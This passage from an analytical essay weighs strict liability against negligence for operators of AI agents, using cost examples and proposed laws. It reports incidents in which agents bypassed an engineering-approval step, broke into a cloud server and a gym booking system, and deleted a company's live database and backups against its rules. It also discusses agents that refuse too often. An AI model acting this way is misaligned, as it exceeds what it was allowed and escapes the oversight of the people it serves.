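The calculation also assumes that clerks make no mistakes. Suppose they would give 500 wrong answers a year, costing customers $100,000, and the agency would owe nothing because even a careful clerk could make these mistakes. Going back to clerks would save the agency $50,000, but the full cost, including customers' losses, would be $350,000, compared with $300,000 for the agent. A rule that is stricter for software than for staff can lead operators to abandon agents that do the job at a lower total cost. One solution is to apply the same standard to both.

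### Why Lior and Weil favor strict liability

Lior's argument is mainly that negligence is hard to prove. A victim will struggle to show carelessness and foreseeable harm when nobody can explain why an AI system behaved as it did, and when the fault may lie with the person who wrote the instructions, the programmer, the company that supplied the training data or the distributor. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone must still decide which of these parties should pay.

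Lior herself has suggested ways to make negligence easier to prove. In her 2024 article, she argues that courts should define foreseeable harm broadly because AI companies know their systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal. A victim should not have to show that the company could have predicted the particular failure. She also told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without access to the underlying data. If judges accept these arguments, there is less need for strict liability. Judges do seem comfortable with existing law. Douglas cites a July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI, which found that courts mostly applied existing doctrines rather than inventing new ones.

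She thinks strict liability should be temporary. She compares AI with the early years of the car, before seat belts and airbags, and expects the law to move to negligence once people know which precautions work. This makes sense, because a court cannot easily define reasonable care before then. But the history of cars does not support the sequence she proposes. American courts generally applied negligence to drivers from the start, and in 1907 a Georgia court expressly refused to class automobiles with ferocious animals because it thought the danger came from the drivers.

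Gabriel Weil is more concerned with disasters. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he presents liability as a way to make developers consider the risks they impose on outsiders, since they would pay more when the danger is greater. He considers negligence, product liability and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities as possible grounds for liability. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for changes to the law so that AI companies are held responsible for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

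No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Weil proposes charging for the risk earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have ended much worse. Suppose an agent's break-in does $1 million of harm, but break-ins like it have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a power failure that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $50 million. A developer with $5 billion in assets would count only $5 million of it, because the developer cannot lose more than it owns. When a break-in ends mildly, a court could make up the difference by adding about $45 million in punitive damages, which the developer could pay.

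The proposal restores the developer's incentive without waiting for the disaster, but it requires a judge or jury to estimate the probability of something that may never have happened. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the correct addition would be about $4.5 million, and few experts could say with confidence which figure was right. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's version would require changing the law.

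A related argument for strict liability also applies to smaller risks. The Institute for Law & AI predicts that judges in negligence cases will ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built a system with certain features at all. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm from both decisions. This extends Shavell's argument about activity levels to design, and it favors strict liability most clearly when the victims are outsiders. The argument is weaker for the travel agency's customers, who chose to deal with the agency and whose $200 losses carry no hidden risk of catastrophe.

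### Proposals aimed at developers

The Trump administration has also embraced liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that this approach would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress that "the creators" of AI should be liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents address who should pay when an agent goes rogue, or how careful developers must be.

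On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would settle part of this question by statute. Its purpose, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service, is to hold developers accountable "for Harms Caused by Their Agents". It would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. That would help the cloud company whose server Alice's agent broke into, because the company has no contract with the developer and might struggle to prove what the developer did wrong.

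The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any US state could adopt. It would classify developing and releasing the most powerful AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be liable without proof of fault or defect if its model caused at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover only companies that train models with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If several such developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole harm and could then claim a share from the others.

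The bill expressly exempts operators, providers that build agents on someone else's model, cloud companies and ordinary users, as long as they are independent of the developer. It also cancels any contract that would make them reimburse the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use such contracts to shift liability to smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model. Victims could still sue an exempt company under other laws, so a careless operator would not necessarily escape liability.

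The bill would change nothing for ordinary errors. With the automated check, the travel agency's errors cost customers $200,000 a year, far below the threshold. Across all the businesses that use a popular model, $200 errors could exceed $1 billion a year if there were more than five million of them, but overpaying for a ticket is not property damage. The thresholds also mean that a developer would be strictly liable for an accident that killed 100 people, but might be liable for one that killed 99 only if the developer was at fault. And the bill does not require developers to carry insurance, although they are least likely to be able to pay for the disasters it covers.

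Other proposals do cover operators. According to Graham, the Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking would impose criminal as well as civil liability. That liability would not be fully strict, because developers would be liable, by Stanciuc's account, if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Bills in several states are closer to the travel agency's situation. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, they would hold companies accountable for financial losses when their customer service chatbots give materially misleading or incorrect information.

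Whether exempting operators makes sense depends on who can prevent the harm. A travel agency cannot remove a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but it can check its agent's answers against its own fare rules, which the developer may never have seen. If only the developer had to pay for false answers about fares, the agency would have no legal reason to buy the automated check.

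### Open-ended losses and careless customers

A legislature can make operators strictly liable for an agent's errors and still limit which losses they must pay for. Operators may otherwise fear strict liability, because one small error can cause a long chain of losses. If the agent gives a photographer the wrong departure time, she may miss a wedding, the couple may demand their money back, and a magazine may lose its cover story. Common law courts have long limited claims for purely financial loss because of such chains. A legislature could cover only what customers lose directly by relying on the agent, so the photographer could recover the price of her flight but the magazine would get nothing.

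Excluding some losses from liability can also keep operators from spending too much on prevention. Suppose the agent wrongly tells travelers that a hotel is full, and the hotel loses $5,000 in profit. If the travelers book similar rooms next door, the neighboring hotel gains about as much. An agency that had to pay the $5,000 might spend thousands of dollars to prevent an error that cost society very little. A cap on total damages is a cruder way to limit liability, because an operator that expects to reach the cap has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

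Strict liability would not make operators pay for mistakes that are entirely the customer's, because it still requires an error by the agent. If a traveller tells the agent that she has a flexible ticket when she bought the cheapest fare, and it correctly describes the rules for flexible tickets, the mistake is hers. If the agent was wrong but she could easily have noticed, a court could reduce her compensation by her share of the fault. If she were one quarter to blame, she would get $150 of her $200.

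Even with this reduction, the agency can still have a financial reason to run the automated check. If customers were one quarter to blame on average, the check would cost $100,000 and save the agency $150,000 in compensation. But arguing over fault in every $200 claim would bring back much of the expense that strict liability is supposed to avoid. A more practical rule would reduce compensation only in clear cases, such as when a customer ignored the correct terms on the payment page or tricked the agent into giving a wrong answer.

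A careful firm pays less in damages than a careless one because it makes fewer errors, but some people also find it unfair that both have to pay. If every victim claims, the careful firm spends less overall, and no judge has to decide which firm was careful. If only one victim in four claims, the automated check costs more than it saves, so the careless firm spends less. The complaint is then justified, and the law has to correct for the missing claims.

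### Paying for the errors it finds

Strict liability can also discourage an operator from looking for errors. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, showed this in 1994 for crimes by corporate employees. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also uncovers more of those that still happen. If the company is strictly liable for every crime that comes to light, monitoring may add more liability than it prevents.

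The same could happen to the travel agency. With the automated check in place, its agent makes 1,000 errors a year, and the agency pays $50,000 in compensation because only one victim in four claims. Suppose that for $10,000 a year it could review the agent's logs and prevent 300 of these errors. The review would also identify the victims of the other 700, and if the agency had to tell them, they might all claim. If they did, compensation would rise to $140,000 and, including the cost of the review, the agency would be $100,000 worse off. It would therefore prefer to skip the review, even though the review would prevent $60,000 of harm for $10,000.

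The multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell propose can solve this problem. If the agency does not review its logs, courts could multiply damages by four, so 250 claims would cost it $200,000. If it does the review and tells every victim, they all claim and ordinary damages are enough. The agency would then pay $140,000 in compensation and $10,000 for the review. The review would save it $50,000, the same amount that society gains.

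In 1997, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard, proposed something similar for corporate crime. Their proposal combined strict liability with heavier penalties for companies that failed to monitor their employees or to report what they found. A court could instead keep a company's internal reviews out of evidence, but that would make it harder for victims to prove their claims.

These solutions are easier to apply to AI agents than to human staff in one respect, because an agent can record every conversation automatically. But an operator that can switch off the recording can avoid discovering its errors. Lawmakers who want strict liability would therefore need to require operators to keep logs, or let courts presume an error when an operator has no record of a conversation it should have recorded.

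## Should an operator pay only if it supervised the agent badly?

If the travel agency buys the automated check, it must still pay under strict liability for the 1,000 errors the check misses. Under negligence in supervision, it would owe nothing for them, because it pays only if it chose, tested, limited or watched its agent without reasonable care. Courts can apply this standard without a new statute, since negligence law already covers most carelessness that harms others. They have not yet settled how much care the operator of an AI agent owes.

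### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, causation, and a loss that is not too remote.

The travel agency clearly owes its customers a duty of care when its agent answers their questions, just as Air Canada owed one under the tort of negligent misrepresentation. It is less clear whether the agency owes a duty to strangers. According to IMDA, Singapore courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides were closely enough connected, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. If the agency owed a duty to everyone whose server its agent might enter, it would owe one to the world at large. Some members of IMDA's working group thought that control could make the connection close enough, because a company that decides where and how an agent works ought to consider whom the agent might harm.

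To prove causation, the claimant must show that better supervision would have prevented her loss. This often involves guesswork when the careless party is a person, but with an AI agent, an expert can run the automated check on the recorded conversation and see whether it flags the wrong answer.

Remoteness limits an operator's liability to the types of harm it could reasonably have foreseen, though the operator need not have foreseen how the harm would happen. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that the agent could lose people money, so it may still be liable.

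### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from an American case about poor supervision. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge was at fault for leaving it unattended. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk when its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

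B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so a court should compare the cost of each one with the expected harm it prevents. Due care therefore requires the automated check, which costs $100,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm, but not human review, which costs another $250,000 and prevents only $80,000.

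The court has to consider each precaution separately. If human review cost $150,000, the two precautions together would cost $250,000 and prevent $280,000 of harm. A court that looked only at these totals would require both, although the review would cost nearly twice what it saved.

Judges seldom have figures this exact, so they usually look at what similar businesses do and how easily the defendant could have avoided the accident. There is little settled practice for AI agents, and members of IMDA's working group found it hard to say what level of safeguards was reasonable.

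### What supervision can consist of

An operator that rents a finished agent cannot retrain the model, but it still makes many decisions that affect the risk. The table gives examples for the travel agency.

| Form of supervision | A careful choice | A careless choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | The agent answers fare questions and passes visa questions to a clerk | The agent gives visa advice that nobody has tested |
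| Testing | Staff ask it 1,000 questions with known answers before launch and after each update | Staff rely on the provider's demonstration |
| Limits on access and spending | It can read bookings but not delete them, and can spend up to $500 | It has an administrator's password and an unlimited card |
| Approval | A clerk confirms every group booking | It books forty rooms without asking anyone |
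| Logs and review | The agency keeps conversations and reads a sample each week | The agency deletes conversations every night |

These measures differ in how far they depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction not to delete bookings works only if the agent follows it, while an account without permission to delete them blocks the agent even if it tries. But technical limits can fail too. IMDA describes an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed approval to release the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement.

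### The $200 errors under negligence

If the travel agency runs its agent without checks, it is in breach, but it should have to pay only for the 1,000 errors that the automated check would have caught, because the other 1,000 would have happened anyway. The table shows the agency's yearly costs if every customer with a good claim brings one.

| Precaution | Cost of checking | Compensation owed | Agency's total | Loss left with customers |
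|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Automated check | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Automated check and human review | $350,000 | $0 | $350,000 | $120,000 |

The agency buys the automated check, which is the efficient precaution, and customers bear the remaining $200,000 in losses. The agency will therefore keep using the agent if it saves $250,000 a year on clerks, even though the full cost, including customers' losses, is $300,000.

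Some courts might not examine causation this closely and might make a careless agency pay for all 2,000 errors. The difference matters when few victims claim. If one in four claims, the agency owes $50,000 under the narrower approach, so it saves money by skipping the $100,000 check. Under the broader approach it owes $100,000 and saves nothing by skipping it.

A court could also set the standard too high. If it wrongly decided that due care included human review, the agency would probably run only the automated check and pay $80,000 to the customers affected by the errors the review would have caught, rather than spend $250,000 on the review.

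### Alice's assistant before a court

In a case invented by IMDA, Alice's assistant broke into a cloud company's servers to book her a class. This case is harder because the victims are strangers and nobody was obviously careless. The provider had warned users in its terms that the assistant might act unexpectedly and that users remained responsible for what it did.

The working group doubted whether Alice or her provider was closely enough connected to the victims to owe them a duty. If a court found a duty, it would ask what each party could have done with what it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. The provider could have tested for such behavior and built in approval steps. Alice could only have worded her instructions carefully and watched the agent.

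The group suggested holding her to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", since the provider marketed the agent to the general public. Some wondered whether even that standard should require her to watch the agent work, because an agent that needs constant watching saves little time.

The Hand formula supports these doubts. Suppose one task in a million ends in a break-in that causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm from Alice's request is then $1, and staying up past midnight to prevent it would cost her more than that. But if the provider's customers set ten million such tasks a year, they can expect ten break-ins and $10 million of harm. The provider may therefore be careless if it refuses to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would prevent most of those break-ins.

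Causation also favors Alice. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it disregarded her instruction to ask first, so clearer instructions would probably have made no difference. The working group warned, however, that such text does not always explain why a model acted as it did. One could also argue that the harm was too remote, because a break-in was an abnormal escalation from everyday errands and nobody could have foreseen this type of harm.

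A court could have reduced the cloud company's compensation if its security had been below the industry standard, but in the hypothetical it met that standard. The group also asked whether companies whose services agents use should take precautions specifically against agents, such as puzzles that block automated visitors.

Alice would therefore probably owe nothing, and the cloud company might fail against the provider and the developer as well.

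Under strict liability, the victims could avoid most of these arguments. The working group imagined a law under which victims could sue any member of a defined group, such as the developer, the provider and the business that deployed the agent. Those companies would then divide the damages among themselves. The working group classified Alice as a user, so she would not have to pay under this law. A rule covering every operator would make her liable for the cloud company's lost business and perhaps for the identity thefts. She probably couldn't pay, and there was little she could have done to prevent the break-in.

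Some members compared an agent's unexpected behavior to the flood in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case. Water had burst from a landowner's reservoir into a neighboring mine, and the landowner had to pay without proof of fault. Other members did not want to class agents as dangerous things. They worried that an agent's harm could spread much further than a flood, and that users who never had to pay would become careless. One compromise was to limit liability to losses within one or two steps of the agent's action. With a limit of one step, the cloud company could claim for its downtime, but customers who lost money to identity thieves probably could not.

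### The Australian gym

A similar incident came to light three months after IMDA's paper. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an Australian man named Andrew asked his assistant to book a popular morning class. He was using OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

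Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waitlist. The agent found that the software let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that when Andrew told the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't.

Alice's agent ignored an instruction to ask first, but Andrew's did roughly what he had requested, in a way he had not approved. If Andrew knew how the agent had obtained the earlier bookings, he had a warning that Alice never had, and a careful person would have told it not to exploit the flaw again. He works for a company that sells AI products, so a court might expect more of him than of Alice. IMDA's working group noted that the law can already hold different people to different standards, as it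 does with different kinds of company director.

The stranger would still struggle to win a lawsuit, because negligence requires proof of loss and a place on a gym's waitlist has little monetary value. The gym's booking software also lacked adequate authorization checks, so its maker could have prevented the problem more easily than Andrew.

The incident matters more for what later operators can be expected to know. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, linked it to official guidance that had already warned of agents finding loopholes. After such a notice, a business can hardly claim that no one would expect a booking agent to break into a booking system.

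### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database and backups too fast for any employee to stop it, so any useful supervision had to be in place before the agent started work.

The safety rules that the agent broke took PocketOS almost no effort to write, so they are weak evidence of care if the company could easily have made the deletion impossible. PocketOS could have kept the access token where the agent could not read it, used a token that did not permit deletion, or stored a backup under a separate account.

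The backup is the clearest example. Suppose it would have cost $600 a year and losing every copy of the data would cost $300,000. Due care then requires the backup if the yearly chance of losing everything is more than one in 500. A company that lets an agent work near its live data probably faces a greater risk, and a separate backup also protects against careless employees and thieves.

It is harder to say whether PocketOS was at fault for the token. Forgetting a token in an old file is a common mistake that looks worse after a disaster. If PocketOS could not reasonably have known that the token could delete the database, the company that issued it may deserve more of the blame.

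PocketOS was also the first to be harmed by the error, so its supervision would matter in two kinds of lawsuit. Car rental businesses that lost money because their records disappeared might sue PocketOS for carelessness. If PocketOS sued the agent's provider or developer, the defendant would point to the token and the missing backup to reduce what it owed.

### Five attempts to define reasonable care

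Scholars and legislators have tried to define the duties of operators and developers more precisely. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combines agency law with the economics of delegation. He imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The user has not said whether the agent may sell on any site, when it must report back, or whether it can pass work to other agents. A careful principal would settle such questions with a human agent in advance, and an operator could do the same with an AI agent.

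But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work when software acts faster than people can follow and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability. Kolt's analysis helps identify what an operator should consider, but a judge could not use it to decide whether PocketOS was careless.

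In *Acting with AI* (2026), Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes a more specific "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements. An agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It must show how certain it is and where its information came from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

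Yao applies the standard to a man who left an agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least meet people there. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao compares the man to the client of an independent contractor, who sets the goal but does not control the methods and so is generally not liable for them. Responsibility could fall on the developer or the business that deployed the agent without a spending cap or approval step. The man might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

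The standard is practical because a court can see fairly easily whether an agent has an approval step. However, much of what the travel agency's agent does would be high-risk under Yao's definition, which covers actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have financial or legal consequences. Asking a person to confirm all of it would remove the benefit of having an agent. The contractor comparison also suits consumers better than businesses. A travel agency that could avoid liability by giving only general instructions would have a reason to supervise less.

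Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate agents that consumers authorize to act for them online. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, such an agent would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. It would also have to record its actions in real time, and its provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure that it complied. No contract could waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices and could remove repeat offenders from a register of approved providers.

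All of this protects the person who uses the agent. For businesses harmed by an agent's fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", the draft would only require the FTC to develop proposals. It would not yet help a hotel left with an unwanted booking or the cloud company in Alice's case. Warner released the draft for comment on June 29, 2026. He had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) appeared two days later.

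The AI Agent Accountability Act, the hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, covers harm to outsiders but sets different tests for operators and developers. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators push AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks") that an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), written before the senators introduced the bill, describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users.

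This test is more lenient on operators than negligence, because an operator that never considered whether its agent might hack anyone could be careless without being reckless. A test based on actual knowledge also gives operators a reason not to investigate the risks. The leniency makes sense for criminal penalties, which the bill also includes, since few people would want Alice to go to prison. But it makes less sense for compensation, because a business that ignored obvious risks should not be better off than one that studied them.

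The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft about AI harms in January 2026. The draft aimed to explain existing law rather than propose a new standard. In a negligence claim under English law, the usual question is whether the people and companies behind the AI system took reasonable care. Judges can adapt that standard as the technology changes, but it does not specify how many conversations an operator must review.

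The table applies the five approaches to the cloud company's claim against Alice.

| Approach | Whose conduct it mainly addresses | Would Alice have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Kolt's use of agency law | Operators and developers | No definite answer |
| Yao's Reasonable Agent standard | Developers | Probably not, because she set only the goal |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Agents' providers | No, because its duties protect users |
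| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Operators and developers | No, because she did not know the agent would hack anyone |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of English law | Anyone who owes a duty of care | Probably not, because she took reasonable care |

### Acts that nobody foresaw

An operator will often argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did. Members of IMDA's working group disagreed about how far this argument should protect the operator. Some thought everyone who builds or uses an agent knows that it may behave unpredictably, and so accepts the risk. They added that an operator chooses how much freedom to give the agent, for example by letting it use a web browser.

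This is partly true, but knowing that something may go wrong does not tell an operator which precaution to take. Negligence turns into strict liability if the operator must guard against every surprise, but the operator will almost never be liable if it must have been able to foresee the exact sequence of events. Requiring it to foresee the type of harm, but not how the harm happens, avoids both extremes in most cases. For example, an operator can foresee that an agent able to make payments may lose someone money, and that one able to open customer files may expose them, even if it cannot predict how.

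When a type of harm really was unforeseeable, a negligence rule leaves the loss with the victim. Making the operator pay could not have led it to take precautions against a harm it had no reason to expect. But liability could still discourage operators from using poorly understood agents for trivial tasks, and give them a reason to look for unidentified dangers.

The category should also shrink as incidents accumulate. IMDA's working group debated a hypothetical break-in by a booking agent in the spring of 2026, and by August a real agent had exploited a gym's software. A precaution that seemed excessive in May could be part of due care by the end of the year. To meet the standard, operators will therefore have to follow reports of other people's accidents.

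### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring a person to approve what the agent does works as supervision only if that person has the time and information to notice mistakes. IMDA's working group accepted that meaningful human approval becomes harder to sustain as agents' work becomes faster and more complex.

Suppose the agency's clerks cost $30 an hour. The $250,000 human review pays for five minutes on each of the 100,000 conversations. If the clerks spent only ten seconds on each, the review would cost about $8,300 and catch very few errors. If a court accepted any human review as due care, the agency could replace its $100,000 automated check with the ten-second review, and its customers would suffer nearly all of the original 2,000 errors.

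People can fail to check a machine's work even when they know they must. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Lawyers have training, a professional duty and a strong personal interest in getting citations right, while a clerk who has just approved 300 correct bookings has less reason to suspect an error in the next one.

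Courts should therefore look at how approval worked in practice. With the automated check in place, careful reviewers would catch about 400 errors a year. If the agency's reviewers rejected only three answers, they probably weren't reading them. An operator can also plant a few errors and count how many its staff find, which would give it much better evidence of care than a policy requiring approval.

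IMDA suggests matching the amount of human involvement to the risk. The agency could let its agent book single rooms, have software flag unusual requests, and send group bookings to a manager. The manager would then see perhaps five decisions a day and could consider each one carefully. Approval must come before the action, and the agent must be unable to proceed without it. Alice's instruction to ask first and the requirement for the absent engineering chief's approval both left an agent able to proceed without approval.

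Users can switch off approval steps, and many will. Yao would treat an informed and specific choice to switch them off as a reason to hold the user partly responsible. But permission to send replies automatically should not count as permission to publish false accusations.

### Missing logs

A claimant who says the agency supervised its agent badly needs evidence of what the agent did and what the agency knew. The agency or its provider holds most of this evidence. Some members of IMDA's working group thought claimants could find it nearly impossible to identify what had gone wrong inside an AI system, especially if the cause lay in its training data. Others replied that victims of complicated accidents have always faced such problems and that courts can adapt.

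Operators can make the problem worse by keeping no records. They may have ordinary business reasons, since storing conversations costs money and creates privacy risks. But Jennifer Arlen's argument about monitoring applies to records too, because a log that helps an operator prevent errors can also help victims prove their claims.

Yao proposes that missing or selective logs should count against whoever controlled the logging, or even shift the burden of proof to them. The agency would then have to show that it supervised its agent properly, which a careful agency could do with its test results and samples. The rule should not harm Alice, because she has no control over what her provider's software records.

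The Warner draft deals with this less well. It requires agents to keep records but lets users have them deleted. That protects privacy when only the user has an interest in the records. But if a user's agent has broken into somebody's server, deleting the records could destroy the victim's evidence.

Logs also vary in how much they prove. A list of files opened, payments made and approvals given is fairly reliable. The agent's written reasoning is less reliable. IMDA notes that a model generates it as text and that it may omit or misstate what led to the action. A court deciding whether PocketOS had allowed its agent too much access would learn more from the token's permissions than from the agent's explanation.

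### Precautions a court cannot see

Judges can see whether the agency bought an automated check, wrote a policy or trained its clerks. Even with complete logs, they have a much harder time assessing whether employees thought carefully about the agent's instructions, chose good test questions or took an odd complaint seriously.

Suppose the agency could spend $15,000 a year on better tests and instructions to prevent another 250 errors that remain after the automated check. This would save customers $50,000, so due care should include it. But if a court would never notice that the agency had skipped this work, the agency already owes nothing and has no legal reason to do it. The total cost then stays at $300,000 instead of falling to $265,000. Under strict liability, the agency would save $50,000 in compensation by doing the work, provided every victim claimed, so it would do the work even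 if no court knew about it.

A negligence rule can also encourage operators to spend money on the wrong precautions. An operator worried about lawsuits will prefer precautions that look good in court, such as approval screens and certificates, even if less visible work prevents more errors. Smaller operators may copy the precautions a large competitor has successfully defended in court, whether or not they suit their own agents.

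This problem may be less serious for AI agents than for people. Nobody can re-create how attentive a driver was on the day of an accident, but an expert could ask a preserved copy of the agency's agent 10,000 fare questions and measure how often it is wrong. If similar agencies get far fewer errors from the same model, the agency probably neglected something, even if nobody can say exactly what. The test is possible only if the agency kept its instructions and settings and the provider kept the old version of the model. It would also cost far more than $200, so it is realistic only when many customers sue together or a regulator brings the case.

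## How would each standard change when an agent admits doubt or refuses?

An operator can also prevent errors by having its agent decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong. The travel agency's agent can refuse outright or pass the question to a clerk. Either way, the agency needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Liability affects how much confidence an operator requires before its agent may answer and how much the operator will spend to improve the agent's calibration.

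### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs the customer L, and the operator pays a share k of that loss. Handing the question to a clerk, who gets it right, costs h. The operator saves money by letting the agent answer if

(1 − p)kL ≤ h

The left side is the compensation the operator expects to pay. Rearranging shows that the agent answers only if p is at least 1 − h/(kL). The table shows this threshold when an error costs $200 and a clerk paid $30 an hour needs 12 minutes, which costs $6.

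| Share of the loss the agency pays (k) | Lowest confidence at which the agent answers |
|---|---|
| All | 97% |
| Half | 94% |
| One tenth | 70% |

The best confidence threshold for letting the agent answer is 97%, because it is based on the customer's whole loss. If the agency has to pay only a tenth of that loss, it will let the agent answer a question that the agent has a 25% chance of getting wrong. The agency expects to pay $5 in compensation, $1 less than a clerk would cost, but the customer's expected loss is $50.

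The share k depends on both the law and how many victims claim. If the agency is strictly liable but only one victim in four claims, k is one quarter and the threshold falls to 88%. The right threshold also changes with the stakes. If the agency pays the whole loss, the threshold is 70% for a $20 seat fee and 99.7% for a $2,000 holiday, so a single confidence setting will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

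### When no clerk is available

At night the agent can only answer or refuse. Suppose a right answer brings the agency $1 in profit and is worth $10 to the customer, while a refusal is worth nothing to either. Under strict liability, the agency expects to gain p × $1 and to pay (1 − p) × $200. It therefore wants the agent to answer only if p is at least 200/201, or 99.5%. A right answer is worth $11 to the agency and the customer together, so the best threshold for them jointly is 200/211, or 94.8%.

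The agent will refuse every question that falls between these two thresholds, although answering would do more good than harm. With a 97% chance of being right, for example, an answer is worth $4.67 on average to the agency and the customer together, but the agency itself would lose $5.03. It generally owes nothing to a customer whose question its agent declines, so it prefers a refusal.

These thresholds are all cases of a formula that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that may decline to classify something. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies it to language models. If R is the payoff from a right answer, W from a wrong one and A from abstaining, the threshold is

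(A − W)/(R − W)

When a clerk is available, the strictly liable agency's payoffs are 0 for a right answer (R), −200 for a wrong one (W) and −6 for abstaining (A), so the agency gains from an answer only if the agent is more than 97% confident. Without a clerk, the payoffs are 1, −200 and 0, and the threshold rises to 99.5%. Strict liability makes W match the customer's loss, but R still leaves out the customer's gain from a right answer.

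William Bishop identified this problem among professional advisers in 1980. According to Goldberg's *Accountable Accountants* (1988), Bishop argued that accountants produce too little information because they cannot charge everyone who benefits from it. Liability for every error can therefore make the shortage worse. An adviser who must pay the full cost of her mistakes, but receives only part of the value of her good advice, can avoid that cost by saying less.

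In the night-time example, the agency keeps one eleventh of the benefit. If it also paid one eleventh of the loss, about $18 per error, it would choose the best threshold, 94.8%. But it would have no reason to buy the automated check, which costs $100,000 a year and would save it only about $18,000 in compensation. A single level of damages cannot give the agency the right incentive both to set the threshold and to buy the check.

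Goldberg, a law professor, replied to Bishop that accountants are paid for useful information indirectly, because a reputation for reliability lets them charge their clients more. A travel agency might similarly win repeat business by answering questions well. If it earned $6 of the $11 instead of $1, its threshold under strict liability would fall to 97.1%. Excessive refusal should therefore be less of a problem for operators with repeat customers.

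Refusals also affect some customers more than others. Ravikumar warns that rewarding models for abstaining could hide unequal service, for example if a model declines medical questions in Swahili because it has learned less in that language. A travel agency under strict liability might likewise serve travellers who ask common questions in English and turn away many others.

### What each standard rewards

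Suppose the agent reports 98% confidence in a group of answers of which only 90% are right. That is above the agency's 97% threshold, so the agency lets the agent answer. Under strict liability, the agency then pays an average of $20 per answer, while a clerk would have cost $6, so discovering the overconfidence would save it $14 per question. If the agency paid only a tenth of each loss, it would expect to pay $2 per answer, which is less than the clerk costs, and would let the agent answer even if it knew the true error rate. Strict liability therefore gives operators the strongest financial reason to improve calibration, as long as most victims claim.

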